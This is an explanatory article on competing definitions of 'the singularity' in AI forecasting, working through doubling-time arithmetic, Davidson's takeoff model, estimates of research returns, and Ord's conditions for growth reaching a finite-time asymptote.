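# Defining "the singularity" as a milestone in AI forecasting

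## What do forecasters mean by "the singularity"?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which artificial intelligence (AI) would advance, or change the world, so fast that the past would no longer be a guide to the future. The word became popular in the 1990s, though the idea is a generation older. Forecasters now give dates and probabilities for the singularity much as they do for elections or recessions, but they don't agree on what would count as one. Some mean the arrival of machines far more capable than people, others mean a pattern in the speed of technical progress, and others mean an upheaval in the economy. The same 10% forecast can therefore be cautious under one definition and bold under another.

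Nathan Young's *The World in 2029* (March 2024) shows how the confusion arises. It describes an imagined day five years ahead and gives Young's quick personal probability for nearly every sentence. He put 90% on "we haven't hit the singularity yet" and 60% on AI systems in 2029 being limited to tasks that took a person one to ten hours in 2024. Yet his narrator finds AI progress "faster than ever", and Young thought it 70% likely that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would have made significant progress on automating the work of AI engineers. So whatever he meant by the singularity, it required more than fast progress in AI.

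Young also posted the piece on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI timelines, and one reader there found the two numbers hard to reconcile. The reader argued that once AI could do ten-hour tasks, staff at the leading AI companies would get at least five times as much work done, and the chance of a singularity within the following months or years was surely not below 15%. A comment further down explained the factor of five by noting that if AI takes over 80% of a researcher's work, the researcher can spend the whole day on the remaining 20%.

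The forecaster Eli Lifland agreed that a probability under 15% looked too low on most reasonable definitions. But he thought the phrase about ten-hour tasks and the phrase "hit the singularity" were both "underdefined", and that more precise wording could change the probabilities a lot. If the first phrase means that AI matches the best human expert on every cognitive task of one to ten hours, he thought very fast progress would clearly follow, partly because such an AI could already do most longer tasks too. He found this much less clear if AI only beats most experts on most such tasks, since the work would still have to pass through slower exchanges with people.

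He then asked what the others had meant by the singularity. One participant said it is when things are "undeniably zooming", with new AI technology coming out daily, or perhaps when a "godlike" artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work) already exists. Another had a hazy picture in which AI was better than 99% of human experts at 99% of tasks. The AGI question on Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, would have resolved to yes, and the site's superintelligence question possibly would have too. This participant said enormous economic growth might begin earlier, when AI was only about as good as people at most things.

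Lifland brought up a more technical definition. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which models how AI that automates research could speed up its own improvement, ties the singularity to the doubling time of "effective compute" getting shorter after "full automation". Lifland did not recommend this definition, and complained that both terms are hard to translate into what AI can do or how it affects the world.

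Some of the disagreement in the thread was about facts, so agreeing on a definition would not have settled it. Lifland pointed out that if companies run short of computing power for experiments, five times as much thinking might raise research output by a factor of only 1.1. How much this dispute matters depends on the definition. It is close to the whole question for someone who means "AI progress keeps accelerating", but it mostly affects the expected date for someone who means "very capable AI exists".

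### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The participants were repeating, without much noticing it, a split that runs through the history of the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), the statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

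Good makes two separable claims. The first is that a certain kind of machine will exist, and the second is that a process of repeated improvement will then take off. Good expected the second to follow from the first, so he had little reason to ask which one should be called "the singularity", but a forecaster who doubts that link has to choose between them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used it to mean a point past which our existing models of the world no longer apply. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023, but it is still debatable whether the first prediction failed, because the means to create superhuman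 intelligence could exist for years before anyone uses them.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, brought the word to its largest audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he dated it to 2045. He based this forecast on long exponential trends, above all in the price and performance of computers. Kurzweil also expected superhuman machines, but his definition concerns the pace and consequences of technological change, so his date and Vinge's are forecasts of different things.

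### An event, a rate or an impact

Most definitions in use belong to one of three families, though plenty of them straddle two.

The first family defines the singularity as the event of superintelligence coming to exist, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The participant who wanted AI to beat 99% of experts at 99% of tasks was defining an event. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* also defines an event, stipulates that it happen within a hundred years, and relates its probability to the probabilities of several other things. Defining an event suits this kind of reasoning, because a forecaster can estimate the chance that human-level machines appear, then the chance that they lead to much better ones, and multiply. It is harder to judge whether the event has happened. On a list of a thousand tasks, a system that passes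 the 99% mark may still fail at ten, and if those ten include choosing which research question to pursue, people are still needed for the step that mattered most to Good.

The second family defines the singularity by how the speed of progress changes, whatever level AI has reached. Davidson's definition is of this kind. *Rebooting the singularity*, an academic paper that defends a weak and a strong version of what it calls the singularity hypothesis, also frames the issue in terms of growth in AI capabilities and models the conditions for strong growth. A definition based on a rate can be met without one based on an event, and vice versa. Progress might accelerate while AI is still worse than the best people in many fields, and superintelligence might arrive after a long period of steady progress. Acceleration also takes time to confirm, because one fast year could be luck and an observer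 needs to see several doublings in a row.

In the third family, the singularity is an impact on the world outside the laboratory, such as explosive economic growth or the end of paid work as most people's source of income (some writers call the latter the "economic singularity"). Davidson's report distinguishes "capability takeoff", how fast AI's abilities rise, from "impact takeoff", how fast its effects do. Most members of the public would care about impact, but it also depends on the most factors, since laws, habits, factories and power stations all come between an AI system and the economy.

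The remark about "undeniably zooming" is hard to interpret because its first half describes a rate and its second half describes an event, the "godlike" AGI. It describes a mood well enough, but two people who both gave it a 10% probability could be imagining quite different years.

### Doublings in small numbers

Understanding the rate family requires the concept of doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. In exponential growth, the doubling time is constant. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every twelve months reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two, 8 after three and 32 after five. Exponential growth feels like acceleration to people living through it because the yearly additions keep growing (1, then 2, then 4), even though the doubling time stays the same.

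If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three, then one and a half), the quantity reaches 16 after 22.5 months, while one that doubles every twelve months has not yet reached 4. This is super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential because its doubling times shrink towards zero. With these numbers, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months, so the quantity would on paper become infinite at month 24. Mathematicians call this kind of vertical asymptote a singularity.

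Doubling times can keep shrinking without growth being super-exponential. Suppose they run 12 months, 11, 10.5, 10.25 and so on, always shrinking but never falling below 10. Growth keeps speeding up, but a plain exponential that doubles every nine months would eventually overtake it. People who use "the singularity" for both falling doubling times and the stronger condition of super-exponential growth can therefore misunderstand each other.

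In Davidson's definition, the quantity that doubles is effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some base year. Physical computation grows with more or better chips, and algorithms become more efficient when they reach the same result with fewer calculations. The term "2022-FLOP" in Lifland's comment uses 2022 as the base year. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that computers perform, and an amount in 2022-FLOP is the number of steps one would have needed with the algorithms of 2022.

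Suppose a company trains a system with 100 units of computation, using algorithms three times as efficient as those of 2022. Its effective compute is 300 units. A year later, it has 200 units of computation and algorithms six times as efficient as those of 2022, so its effective compute is 1,200 units. Computation and algorithmic efficiency each doubled during the year, so effective compute quadrupled, which is a doubling time of six months.

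Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured something close to this for an older branch of AI: the number of operations needed to train a program to classify images as well as AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system. Between 2012 and 2019 that number fell by a factor of 44, which means algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Under the original version of Moore's law (the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips), hardware efficiency would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same period. As they observed, the two gains multiply, so a fixed budget would buy 484 times (44 × 11) as much effective compute, a doubling every nine or ten months. The figures come from a single task and are weak evidence about today's systems, but they give a rough sense of how large the combined gains can be.

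The start of a rate-based singularity could be undramatic. If effective compute doubles every ten months for five years, it grows 64-fold. That is a huge change, but no singularity has begun on this definition because the doubling time stayed constant. If the doublings after full automation instead take ten months, then nine, then eight, then seven, the definition's condition holds so far. Those four doublings take 34 months instead of 40. Saving six months over nearly three years is not an obvious acceleration, and it might not be visible at all from outside the laboratories.

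### One forecaster, three probabilities

Suppose a journalist asks a forecaster with settled, consistent views for the chance of the singularity by the end of 2035. She thinks superintelligence is 50% likely to exist by then, so if the journalist uses "the singularity" to mean an event, her answer is 50%.

If the journalist means a rate, the forecaster has to combine two probabilities. She gives a 60% chance that AI research will be fully automated early enough for the trend afterwards to show. If that happens, she gives a 50% chance that each doubling would come sooner than the last, because new ideas might get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Her answer is 60% × 50%, or 30%.

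To forecast an impact, such as a world economy growing several times faster than it ever has, she starts again from the 50% for superintelligence and asks whether the effects would arrive in time. *My AI Opinions* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the gap between AGI and its spread through the economy as a separate forecasting problem. The gap might be short because AGI could do the work of adoption itself, from setting up the software to training a client's employees, so a firm could sign a contract one day and see the integration begin the next. Regulation is a strong reason to expect a long gap, and accounts for much of the probability the post puts on a gap of more than three years. Our forecaster leans towards a long gap and gives the effects a one-in-five chance of arriving before 2036 if superintelligence does. Multiplying this by the 50% gives 10%, ignoring the possibility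 of an economic transformation without superintelligence.

Her answers of 50%, 30% and 10% are consistent, even though they all describe the same future. Other forecasters could rank the probabilities differently. Someone who agrees with the LessWrong participant that AI of roughly human ability could be enough to set off enormous growth, but doubts that machines will go far beyond that level soon, might put 40% on the impact and 15% on the event.

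The choice of definition also affects dates, even for a forecaster with no uncertainty. Suppose she is convinced that doubling times will start to shorten in 2030, that superintelligence will exist in 2032, and that the economy will take off in 2038. She must then say that the singularity will have come by the end of 2031 if the term means shortening doubling times, but not if it means superintelligence or economic takeoff.

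## How does the doubling-time definition work?

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model, a set of equations, to estimate how many years will pass between the point when AI could take over 20% of the world's cognitive work and the point when it could take over all of it. To reach either point, AI must be both capable enough to do the work and cheap enough to run in large numbers. The definition of the singularity that Lifland brought to the LessWrong thread concerns what happens after the second point.

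### The loop from effective compute to research

At the centre of the model is the effective compute in the world's largest training run, the long computation in which an AI system learns. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published the work, Davidson writes it as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" is the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson splits the physical computation into FLOP per dollar, which rises as chips improve, and spending.

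The three quantities multiply, so their growth rates add. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year while hardware and software each improve at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year (compounding continuously), so it doubles about every seven and a half months and rises a millionfold in 13 years. Growth doesn't accelerate in this example because the three rates stay constant. Any acceleration has to come from AI doing some of the research.

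Davidson links effective compute to automation with two guesses. He supposes that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training one able to do 20% of the tasks would take 10^32. He interpolates for the percentages in between. The guesses differ by a factor of 10,000, but he considers any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

The next step links automated tasks to faster research. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in software research. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much attention and total output at least doubles. If AI also does far more work on its own half than people ever did, output rises further, but the tasks people still do increasingly limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck, even unlimited AI labour on the automated half would multiply output by only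 another four, for a total factor of eight.

In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies research output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. The fivefold speed-up in the LessWrong thread is the lower end of the range for x = 80%.

Davidson assumes that each doubling of the total research done on a technology doubles its performance a fixed number of times. When he fitted this rule to past data, he got about five doublings for hardware and 1.25 for software. Better hardware and software raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the loop repeats.

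*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's mathematical documentation, expresses the loop with three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their output in one time step determines how much capital, compute and automation there is in the next. The modeller chooses in advance how the size of the human workforce changes over time.

Spending also speeds up progress. Davidson expects investment to surge after what he calls "wake up", when companies and governments grasp how much money AI could make. He expects this to happen when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. The effects of investment and automation multiply, so if people double their research effort and AI doubles it again, total effort quadruples.

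With Davidson's best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% of tasks automated would take about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with help from AI. He and his collaborators also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median was about three years according to his summary and 3.6 according to the model's documentation. These estimates cover only the period before full automation, and a singularity in Lifland's sense can only begin after it. Davidson writes that he focused more on the transition to AGI than on its aftermath.

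### Davidson's words and Lifland's

The phrase "software-only singularity" is Davidson's. In the Open Philanthropy summary, he thinks AGI would more likely than not set one off, with "software progress becoming faster and faster" until AI's total cognitive output has grown by several orders of magnitude. Lifland's wording about effective compute is best treated as a paraphrase.

Lifland's definition and Davidson's phrase describe slightly different events. Effective compute includes chips and money, whereas Davidson's phrase is about software. If, after full automation, the efficiency of algorithms kept doubling every six months while robots built chip factories at an ever faster pace, the doubling time of effective compute would shorten. This would be a singularity under Lifland's definition, but not a software-only one.

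Davidson's description also specifies the amount of improvement, which is several orders of magnitude. An acceleration that stopped after software had improved threefold would fall well short of that, but Lifland's paraphrase sets no minimum, so a couple of slightly shorter doublings could satisfy it. The paraphrase also doesn't specify whose effective compute it means. In Davidson's model the term usually refers to the largest training run, but his description of the software-only singularity refers to growth in the output of all the AI systems at work.

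A smaller discrepancy concerns the base year. The full report counts computation in "2020-FLOP" and weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. In his forum post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson weights them by their value in 2022, and Lifland wrote of "2022-FLOP". The base year of the algorithms does not affect doubling times. If algorithms became twice as efficient between 2020 and 2022, 10^36 2020-FLOP equals 5 × 10^35 2022-FLOP. Every figure in the series halves, so the doubling time stays the same. The base year of the tasks matters more because it changes what AI must be able to do before automation counts as full.

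Davidson assumed that AI software was doubling about once a year through human effort alone. He expected that by the time someone trains an AGI, there would be enough computing power to run so many copies of it that software research labour would rise more than tenfold. These copies would need no sleep and might think much faster than people, so he thought the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less. But we can't tell from a single fast doubling whether the next one will be faster still.

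### Why the threshold is r = 1

To isolate the effect of software, suppose the number of chips stops growing on the day AI takes over all AI research. Each time the AIs double the efficiency of their own software, the same chips can run twice as many of them, which speeds up research. But they have also used up some of the easier ideas, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress accelerates if the speedup outweighs the extra work.

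The returns parameter r captures the balance. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the work that anyone, human or AI, has ever put into the problem. If S is the level of software and R is the cumulative research input, then with suitable units

S = R^r

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). When r = 1, R must go from 1 to 2, then to 4, then to 8, so successive doublings of software require 1, 2 and 4 units of new research. In general, each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

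The workforce has meanwhile grown too. If the amount of AI labour is proportional to S, there are twice as many AI researchers at every stage of the new doubling as there were at the same stage of the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra labour gives the ratio between one doubling time and the next:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r = 1, the exponent is zero and the ratio is 1, so doubling times stay constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the ratio is above 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes one month.

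| r | Each doubling time as a multiple of the last | First four doublings (months) | Total time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1, 1.19, 1.41, 1.68 | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | no limit |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 | 7.7 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | 3.4 months |

Davidson's fitted value of 1.25 is therefore on the accelerating side, and under the formula software would become infinitely good before the end of the eighth month. Real software can't do that, so the formula must stop holding at some point, but it could still describe many doublings before then.

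Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary research office in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. ("Software intelligence explosion" is another name for the software-only singularity.) One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling requires four papers, the two AIs also need two months, and the pace stays constant. If it requires only three, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it requires six, they need three months, and progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle".

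Software can still improve a great deal in a fizzle. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of 30 days, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with how much the best AI systems now improve in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. This would not be a singularity under the doubling-time definition, even though AI that could already do all of AI research would have become far better within months.

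The derivation depends on AI labour growing in proportion to software. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objected to a similar assumption, that the number of "AI researchers" rises in proportion to effective compute. If doubling software raises useful labour by only 62% (a factor of 2^0.7), the ratio of each doubling time to the last becomes 2^(1/r − 0.7). Then r has to exceed 1.43 for progress to accelerate, and with Davidson's 1.25 each doubling would take 7% longer than the last. Labour could also grow faster than software, since better software may make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run.

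### Estimating r from human research

The definition of r does not depend on who does the research, so forecasters can estimate it before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the cumulative human effort behind it has grown. If software improves at 30% a year while cumulative effort grows at 20%, r is 1.5.

Davidson's estimate of r depends heavily on its inputs. In most measurements he found, algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but to be conservative he assumed two and a half years for the kind of algorithm that might train an AGI. He also called his estimate of the growth in research spending "shaky". With the same spending estimate and a doubling time of 15 months, r would have been 2.5 instead of 1.25.

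In their March 2025 Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson drew on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. A rougher calculation for algorithms in general gave about 4, because their efficiency had improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

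Nearly all these central estimates are above 1, but this is weaker support for a software-only singularity than it appears. The range for image recognition, the case closest to modern AI, includes values above and below 1. It also relies on a count of researchers, whose average quality may have changed as the field grew. And Epoch measured the computation needed to train a system, while the loop in the derivation depends on the computation needed to run one.

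Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out a good deal of progress. Companies also improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it on particular kinds of work or giving it tools, and Eth and Davidson thought this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two, since efficiency measures don't fully capture an AI's ability to do things its predecessor couldn't. Their best guess was that r is currently between 1 and 4.

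### Experiments need chips too

That guess comes from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. Researchers learn which ideas work by training models, which takes chips. The growing stock of chips may have caused much of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers. If so, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

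In the extreme case, experiments limit research so tightly that extra labour adds nothing, and software doublings slow down whatever the value of r. The amount of useful research done each month stays constant, but each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. With r = 1.25, each doubling therefore takes 1.74 times as long as the one before, and with r = 2 it takes 1.41 times as long. A software-only singularity therefore requires labour and experiments to be at least partly interchangeable.

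Davidson's Full Takeoff Model allowed from the start that a shortage of computing power for experiments can slow software progress. It treats that computing power as an input to software research, like machines and equipment in the rest of the economy. His Open Philanthropy summary lists expensive experiments as one reason a software-only singularity might not happen, though he still expected superintelligence within a year of AGI.

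The best reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. The supply of experiments then grows with S, much as the supply of AI labour does. The reply is weaker if the informative experiments are always on the largest models, since researchers would then need larger experiments after each advance.

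Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its leading 2023 model, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Eth and Davidson add that abundant AI labour could get more out of each run by catching bugs beforehand, designing better tests and stopping the run once the answer is clear. AI researchers could also turn to work that needs few large experiments, such as improving prompts or the software tools around a model.

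Some of this is speculative, and the paper still reduces its estimate. It puts r at about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, with lower values if progress depends on large experiments. That range includes values above and below the threshold, so either outcome is possible even if we accept all the evidence about past progress.

Eth and Davidson also consider the time it takes to train each new generation of AI. Training a leading model can occupy a large data centre for months, which seems too slow for doublings that take a week, but developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, for instance, a company could finish the next run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into it. This works only while efficiency improves fast enough to allow both shorter runs and better models. Eth and Davidson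 conclude that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion without preventing it.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) goes through the adjustments to r one at a time, starting with Epoch's figure for image recognition and ending with a median estimate of r for when AI first automates all AI research.

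| Step | Reason for the change | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Greater ability | More efficient training also yields more capable AI, which is worth extra copies | 2.8 |
| Later improvements | Fine-tuning, tools and prompting add to the gains from training | 4 |
| Experiments | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
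| Scale of hardware | Researchers no longer get new, larger machines with easy discoveries to make | 1.7 |
| Passage of time | Ideas will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The median ends up close to where it began only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first two adjustments almost triple r, and the next three cut the result by 70%. Each involves a lot of judgement. In the adjustment for greater ability, for example, the paper assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth 2 doublings of the AI workforce, which lies between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

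The correction for experiments is fairly small, from 4 to 3. One reason is that the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have not been able to run a growing number of these experiments. If past progress didn't depend on such growth, a fixed number might matter less than the objection suggests.

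The correction for hardware scale is larger. Some algorithms only become useful on machines of a certain size, so each increase in scale may have given researchers new, easy discoveries to make. Hernandez and Brown avoided much of this effect by holding performance fixed, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Epoch's method gave nine months, so the paper multiplies r by 9/16.

The paper also refines the formula for doubling times. Twice as many researchers rarely make progress twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. Under the paper's median assumptions, doubling the AI workforce speeds up software progress by 23%. Each doubling of software also makes further improvements harder to find, which slows progress by 16%. The net gain in speed is about 3.5%, so each doubling takes roughly 97% as long as the last. The simpler formula, with the same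 r of 1.2, gives 89%.

This acceleration is very gentle. If the ratio stayed at 97% for ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement in software, a doubling time of one month would shrink to about three weeks. The bigger change comes at the beginning. The paper assumes that software has been doubling every three months in recent years and estimates that full automation would speed up progress by a factor of two to 32, with a median of about eight. At the median, the doubling time would drop from three months to about 11 days in a single step.

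Lifland's wording leaves it unclear whether that step counts. If "getting shorter" means shorter than before full automation, then almost any large increase in research labour would cause a singularity, whatever the value of r. If it means that each doubling after full automation takes less time than the last, a singularity requires r to exceed 1. Only the second reading matches Davidson's description of progress that becomes faster and faster.

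On this reading, Forethought puts the probability of acceleration, at least initially, at about 60%. This follows almost directly from the range chosen for r. The paper treats values from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible and gives equal weight to equal ratios, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. About 58% of that distribution is above 1. Before the correction for the passage of time, the median was 1.7, and the same relative spread around it would have given a probability of about 74%. The 60% therefore summarizes Forethought's uncertainty about r, and anyone who disagrees with a step in the table should adjust it.

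How much progress happens in a year is a separate question from whether progress accelerates. The paper gives about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the recent overall pace, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These figures depend heavily on the initial jump in speed and on how much room for improvement remains, so it is a coincidence that acceleration and three years of progress both get about 60%.

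The model also assumes that labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power to some extent. With its median values, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips gives ten times as much research input, and adding more labour always helps. The paper acknowledges that this assumption matters, because a hard limit on experiments would make doubling times lengthen however favourable the other numbers were. Some evidence suggests a softer limit. In interviews for AI 2027, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress that Lifland co-wrote, AI researchers thought that a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by 40%. But they were guessing about laboratories run by people, which are very different from the conditions that matter here.

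In the paper's model, r falls over time even if it starts above 1. The paper estimates that training efficiency could improve by another six to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and the model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at those limits. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the available doublings. Software progress would then begin to slow, with most of the possible improvement still to come.

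## Do ever-shorter doublings have to end in a singularity?

A curve can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at a finite date. Doubling times can shorten in both the simpler formula for software progress and Forethought's model, but only the simpler formula has a vertical asymptote, which appears whenever r is above 1. This difference affects what someone who forecasts "the singularity" is claiming.

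In the earlier example, the doubling times form a halving series of 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and the quantity has an asymptote at month 24. In a harmonic series, the doubling times are instead 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, which gives 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months for the first five.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed, halving series | Months elapsed, harmonic series |
|---|---|---|
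| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 10 | just under 24 | 35.1 |
| 100 | just under 24 | 62.2 |
| 1,000 | just under 24 | 89.8 |

The total time taken by the harmonic series of doublings grows without limit, unlike that of the halving series. Its third and fourth doublings take 7 months together, the next four take 7.6, and the next eight take almost 8. Each later batch also has twice as many doublings as the one before and lasts more than six months. Both quantities eventually grow faster than any exponential, and an observer at 18 months could not tell them apart, because each would have doubled once in the first 12 months and again in the next 6.

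The curve with the asymptote is not always the more dramatic one. Suppose a third quantity also starts with a 12-month doubling, and each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last, the ratio implied by Forethought's median assumptions. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite total, and the quantity reaches its asymptote after 400 months, or a little over 33 years. By then the harmonic series would have completed about 170 trillion doublings, and it would have been ahead from the second doubling until an immeasurably short time before the end. No real quantity could double that often, so whether a curve has an asymptote is a poor guide to how alarming it would be to live through.

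### The blow-up condition

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for whether accelerating growth has an asymptote. He starts from the equation that most recent models of AI improving AI have in common. If A is the level of AI and k is a constant, then

rate of improvement = k × A^p

Ord calls the exponent r, but it is called p here to avoid confusion with the returns parameter. If p is 0, A grows in a straight line, and if p is ½, it grows with the square of time. If p is 1, growth is exponential. For any p above 1, A grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date. The simple software formula is a special case with p = 2 − 1/r, so the threshold r = 1 corresponds to p = 1, and Davidson's fitted r of 1.25 corresponds to p = 1.2.

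No value of p gives super-exponential growth without an asymptote. Ord's point is that this comes from the choice of equation. He replaces k × A^p with any function f(A) that stays positive, and asks how long A takes to climb from its starting level to infinity. A small gain dA takes a time of dA divided by f(A). Adding up all these times gives

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

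If the integral is finite, there is an asymptote, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the integral equals 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. With f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same amount of time, and reaching infinity requires infinitely many doublings, so the total time is infinite.

His counterexample is f(A) = A log A. The proportional growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling. The doubling times therefore shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, as in the harmonic series, whose sum is infinite, so the integral is infinite too. A grows as a double exponential, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially, but it is finite on every date. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four.

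Ord thinks such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. He admits that the range of functions between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow. Raising the log A factor to a power of 1.01 would make the integral finite, producing an asymptote. Fairly mild diminishing returns would push growth back below exponential.

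Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, also finds no asymptote in the logarithmic case, though most versions of his model have one. Kurzweil, who did most to popularize "the singularity," thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. According to Ord, he too preferred the logarithmic equation, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

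### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one round of this loop the generation time. It differs from doubling time because one generation might improve AI by 10% or by a factor of a thousand.

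The difference matters because a fixed generation time rules out an asymptote altogether. Suppose the level of AI starts at 2, a new generation arrives every six months, and each generation adds the square of its own level to the next. (The first generation has level 2, so it adds 4 and the next has level 6.)

| Month | Level of AI | Improvement over the previous generation | Average doubling time since then |
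|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | | |
| 6 | 6 | 3-fold | 3.8 months |
| 12 | 42 | 7-fold | 2.1 months |
| 18 | 1,806 | 43-fold | 1.1 months |
| 24 | 3,263,442 | 1,807-fold | 0.55 months |

The continuous version of this rule, f(A) = A² per generation, has an asymptote at month 3, before the second system exists. The step-by-step version has no asymptote, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

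Every row of the table covers half a year, and the average doubling times in the last column shrink because the number of doublings per row rises, from about 1.6 in the first six months to 10.8 in the last six. The column therefore doesn't imply an asymptote, even though it resembles the halving series, which has one. This is why Ord uses shrinking doubling times to identify super-exponential growth but insists on generation times when he asks whether there is an asymptote.

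An asymptote is possible if the generation time shrinks to zero fast enough. Ord borrows an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, who imagined in 1985 that AI could do all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs doing the work then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

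Ord proves that AI improving in steps reaches an asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the level of AI grows without bound. If generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no asymptote however much each generation improves on the last. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years, and there is an asymptote even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount.

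The proof is sound, but its relevance depends on how short a generation can become. Ord surveys loops of very different lengths. AI might redesign its own scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, improve the main training run in months, and take decades to develop a successor to today's chip-printing technology. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each affects a small part of what makes AI good at research.

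Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. This would shrink the longer loops, and if the gains never ran out, it could in principle produce an asymptote. Ord instead expects training time to reach a minimum above zero. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured that minimum, but a training run that takes no time is much harder to believe in than one that takes a day.

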